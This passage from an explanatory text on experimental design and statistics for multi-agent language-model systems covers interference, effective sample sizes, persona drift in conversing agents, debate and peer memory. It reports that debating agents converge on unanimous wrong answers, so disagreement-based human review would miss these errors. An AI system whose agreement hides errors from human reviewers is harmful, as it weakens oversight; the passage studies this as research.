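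The estimates depend on how accurate the exposure mapping is. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) compares the assumption that the mapping is correct to the older assumption of no interference. Counting instructed peers may work as a mapping for one round in which every agent reads every other agent. It fails in a chain, because an instruction to the first agent can affect all the others, while an instruction to the last can affect none.

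More rounds make a simple mapping harder to defend. If eight agents sit in a ring and each reads its two neighbours, a change to one agent's first answer can reach every other agent within four rounds. After thirty rounds, any detail of the assignment might affect any agent. In the extreme case where every assignment gives each agent a unique exposure, Aronow and Samii point out that the experiment cannot provide meaningful estimates of average exposure effects.

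Some exposures also hardly ever occur. If a coin flip decides whether each agent gets the instruction, an agent that reads one peer has a 50% chance of reading no instructed peer. For a hub that reads seven, the chance is 1 in 128. These probabilities are known from the design, so a researcher can use the inverse probability weighting described earlier, but each run in which the hub reads no instructed peer would then get a weight of 128, compared with 2 for the agent that reads one peer.

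Hudgens and Halloran (2008) addressed this problem by assuming partial interference, where units affect one another only within their own group. In their two-stage design, researchers randomly assign treatments first to groups and then to individuals within them. Aronow and Samii analyse a school experiment of this kind, in which some schools hosted an anti-conflict programme and some students in those schools took part.

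Partial interference is a strong assumption for schools in one town but a mild one for separate runs of a multi-agent system, if the runs share no memory, files or other state. A researcher can therefore assign whole runs to communication or to a no-peer control and compare the average outcomes of the two groups, without describing who influenced whom inside a run. The result is the effect of allowing communication in a system of that size and layout. It does not separate the influence of peers' first answers from the influence of answers they revised after reading others'.

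### Counting runs instead of agents

Agents in the same run have read the same messages, so their outcomes may be correlated. With R runs of m agents and a correlation ρ between outcomes in the same run, the effective number of independent agents is

Rm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

This is the earlier formula for correlated voters, applied to the precision of an average. For 8 runs of 8 agents with ρ = 0.5, it gives 64 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 14 independent observations. A researcher who treated all 64 as independent would get standard errors less than half the correct size. If there were no effect, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would then find one about 36% of the time.

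Adding more agents to each run would hardly help. Eight runs of 100 agents would provide only about as much information as 16 independent agents, while 32 runs of eight would provide as much as 57. A simple solution is to reduce each run to one number, such as its agents' average, and test those numbers.

### Thirty rounds of conversation

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested whether conversation changes agents in ways unrelated to its topic. Each run had eight copies of a Qwen3 model with identical instructions and settings. In one scenario, Greenfield, the agents divided a $10 million community grant among five areas. In the other, Riverton, they divided a company's $5 million budget for adapting its workforce to AI. Half of the agents privately received a brief favouring one set of priorities, and the other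 half a brief favouring another.

In the conversation condition, agents talked in pairs for thirty rounds, only with agents that had the same brief. In the brief-only condition, agents got the same briefs but did not talk. All agents completed a ten-item personality questionnaire at the beginning and end. Each agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five trait scores and ranges from 0 to 20. Further runs left out the briefs so that the researchers could examine briefs and conversation separately.

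A third condition, solo generation, kept the briefs and replaced conversation with private writing. In each round, every agent reasoned about the budget three times without addressing or imagining another person. This took 720 calls per run to produce text, the same as the conversations. The table shows the average drift per run, with 95% intervals for the differences:

| | Greenfield | Riverton |
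|---|---|---|
| Brief only (5 runs) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Solo generation (5 runs) | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Conversation (8 runs) | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Conversation minus brief only | +0.917 (0.620 to 1.205) | +0.912 (0.584 to 1.255) |
| Solo generation minus brief only | +0.688 (0.362 to 1.013) | +0.713 (0.513 to 0.925) |
| Conversation minus solo generation | +0.230 (−0.028 to 0.484) | +0.200 (−0.100 to 0.514) |

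The first difference is well established for this model. In Greenfield, all eight conversation runs drifted more than any of the five brief-only runs. There are 1,287 ways to divide thirteen runs into groups of eight and five, and only the actual division gives a difference this large, so p = 0.0008. In Riverton, p = 0.0039. The effect is modest, about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale.

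Solo generation produced 75% of this difference in Greenfield and 78% in Riverton. Zheng and colleagues describe the contrast between conversation and brief only as the total effect of interaction, which includes the text that accumulates in an agent's memory. The comparison with solo generation is more relevant to whether peers matter, because its baseline is what the same agents would have done without anyone to talk to. Both intervals for that comparison include zero.

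The remaining difference could still be real. It averages 0.21 over the two scenarios, with an approximate interval of −0.02 to +0.45, which we calculated from the published run averages. With this much variation between runs, a study in one scenario would need about 30 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The conditions were also imperfectly matched, because the researchers ran solo generation later and with a different hardware setup, and they matched the number of calls but not the amount of text.

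The main result also depends on the choice of baseline. Agents with neither a brief nor conversation drifted more than agents with only a brief, by 0.43 in Greenfield and 0.27 in Riverton. Agents with both drifted only 0.49 and 0.65 more than agents with neither, although the group with neither had just three runs per scenario. Without briefs, conversation increased drift by 1.23 in Greenfield (p = 0.018) and by 0.38 in Riverton, where the increase could easily be due to chance.

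With the questionnaire's temperature set to zero, the difference in drift between the conversation and brief-only conditions grew to 1.23 and 1.09. But the brief-only agents answered an identical prompt twice, so their drift was exactly zero. Any added text that changed an answer would have counted as drift, whether or not a peer wrote it, so the larger difference does not establish that interaction with a peer caused the drift.

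What the agents wrote about the budget provides better evidence of peer influence. Zheng and colleagues compared how many words agents shared with members of their own group and with the other group. In Greenfield, the difference in overlap grew from 0.059 to 0.087 during conversation but hardly changed during solo generation (0.026 to 0.024). In Riverton, it grew from 0.040 to 0.067 during conversation and shrank during solo generation. Some of this growth is just shared vocabulary, which is expected among agents that read each other's text.

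Results for other models varied widely. In tests with eight conversation runs and five brief-only runs per scenario, conversation increased DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's drift by 1.65 in one scenario and 1.29 in the other. The increases for GPT-4.1-mini were 0.11 and 0.003, which could be due to chance. GLM-4.7-Flash answered the questionnaire almost at random, so its results are uninformative. None of these tests included solo generation, so they do not show whether the other models needed conversation partners to drift.

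The paper's title claims that interaction breaks the independence of agents, but a change in average drift does not establish this, since the average could change even if each agent drifted independently of the others. The correlation between agents' drift in the same run is more direct evidence. With conversation, it was −0.08 in Greenfield and 0.03 in Riverton. Without conversation, it was 0.13 and 0.04 respectively, so the highest value came from agents that never communicated. Zheng and colleagues treat the negative correlation as zero, so by the formula above, the 64 conversing agents were equivalent to 64 independent agents in Greenfield and about 52 in Riverton.

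These correlations are imprecise, because each comes from only five or eight runs, and they concern the amount of drift, not its direction. Runs are still the right unit of analysis, because the researchers set the condition for whole runs. The choice of unit matters most when there are few runs. In a check without the agents' structured memory, Zheng and colleagues compared three conversation runs with three runs that had neither briefs nor conversation. In Greenfield, a test that treated the agents as independent gave p = 0.00000006, while a test on whole runs gave p = 0.10, the lowest value possible with three runs on each side.

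### More agreement than accuracy

Batra and colleagues ran experiments on single replies and also studied how debate affects a group's decision. Groups of three copies of a model answered questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety, then either debated or privately revised their answers for three rounds. Each question had one group per condition, and the researchers resampled whole questions to calculate intervals.

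| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous errors, debate minus private revision | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Debates from a 2–1 split to unanimity that kept the first majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

The gains over the first vote are small, and Llama's could be due to chance. They also include the effect of a second attempt. Debate was not clearly more accurate than private revision for Qwen or Gemma, much like the GPT-4o groups discussed earlier. Debate did do better than private revision for Llama, because private revision made Llama's group decisions worse.

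Llama's small average change combines two larger changes that nearly cancel. After debate, its accuracy was 4.2 points higher than the first vote's on safety questions (78.1% against 73.9%) but 4.1 points lower on knowledge questions (71.6% against 75.7%). A developer who used this system only for knowledge questions would get more accurate answers by keeping the first vote.

Debate changed agreement much more than accuracy. Groups that began with a 2–1 split became unanimous two to three times as often after debate as after private revision, usually on the answer that already had two votes. This resembles the example of the outvoted agent. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after private revision.

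Three agents voting by majority make the same wrong decision whether they split 2–1 or all agree, but only a split is a sign of a possible error. After twelve rounds of debate on a set of 600 questions, Qwen agents agreed on 99.3% of them, compared with 83.6% after twelve rounds of private revision. A developer who sent every disagreement to a person for review would therefore send fewer than 1 in 100 questions after debate and about 16 in 100 after private revision. The reviewer would never see the unanimous errors. Among questions with reference answers, the agents were unanimously wrong on 13.7% after debate and 8.8% after private revision.

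To measure how much independence remains, Batra and colleagues used the formula for correlated voters with three agents:

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between agents' correctness on the same question. The researchers focused on questions where the agents' first answers differed, to limit the correlation that question difficulty alone produces. The table adds three-round results to the twelve-round figures given earlier.

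| Rounds | Effective voters, debate | Effective voters, private revision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15–1.33 | 1.80–2.34 |
| 12 | 1.02–1.07 | 1.70–2.10 |

The ranges cover the three models. After twelve rounds, they correspond to correlations of 0.90–0.97 with debate and 0.21–0.38 with private revision. Both conditions used the same questions and the same number of attempts, so the difference is good evidence that communication made the agents succeed and fail together.

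A group can decide well even when its number of effective voters (n_eff) is low. If three agents always settled on the best of their first answers, they would be right or wrong together, so n_eff would be 1, but the debate would still have helped. A low n_eff does mean that another vote after the debate would add almost nothing, and that three agreeing debaters are not three independent confirmations.

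The long debates also give less precise estimates of error than of agreement, because only about 45 groups had both reference answers and an initial disagreement. Among these, Qwen groups ended unanimously wrong 40.0% of the time after debate (interval 26.7 to 55.6) and 20.9% of the time after private revision (9.3 to 34.9).

### Memory that connects one question to the next

In all these experiments, each run started afresh. If agents keep a memory of earlier tasks, one task can affect the next, so separate questions are not independent. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) studied such a system in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*. Six agents each received one passage about a question, but only two of the passages contained useful evidence. In each of three rounds, a program chose a peer for every agent, and the agent read that peer's answer and revised its own.

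The program used 40 questions to learn which peers' answers were followed by good revisions. It then handled 40 new questions, starting either with this memory (warm) or without it (cold). The researchers repeated the sequence twelve times per model with different random seeds, calling each repetition a lineage. Each condition produced 2,880 final answers, but the researchers based their intervals on the twelve lineages.

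Memory should have helped, because the same two agents had the useful passages throughout. It raised the share of choices in which an agent read another agent with evidence, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B (interval 0.8 to 9.0) and by 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B (1.8 to 6.4). Its effect on final answers was uncertain. On a 100-point measure of word overlap with the reference answer, memory changed Qwen's score by −1.3 points (−3.2 to +0.6) and Gemma's by +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0).

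These results are experimental, because the researchers set the starting memory and kept the questions and passages the same. Their analysis of what happened after each consultation is observational. When a Qwen agent read a peer's answer that differed from its own, its revised answer matched the peer's 27.4% of the time in the cold condition and 25.6% in the warm one. This difference may not mean that memory made agents less willing to adopt an answer, because memory also changed which peers they read and on which questions. Chu and colleagues caution that the message, the reader's earlier answer and the sampling could all affect the revision.

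Another condition in the same study could support a stronger comparison because the program chose peers at random. Chance therefore decided whether an agent read a peer with evidence or one without. Researchers could estimate the effect of consulting a better-informed peer by comparing agents' first revisions after reading each kind of peer, separately for agents with and without evidence of their own.

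The researchers also tested what happens when memory goes out of date. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, they moved the useful passages to other agents after the learning phase. Memory then lowered the final score by 1.5 points (interval −2.8 to −0.2). In runs where the passages stayed put, memory changed the score by −0.1 points (−1.9 to +1.7). The difference between the two effects was −1.4 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +0.7. Because that interval includes zero, the results do not show that moving the passages made memory more harmful, even though only the first effect's interval excludes zero.

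All lineages of a model used the same 80 questions, so these intervals describe how much the results would vary with new seeds and passage assignments, but not with new questions. Similarly, more runs of the conversation experiment by Zheng and colleagues would give a better estimate for Greenfield and Riverton but would still cover only those two topics.
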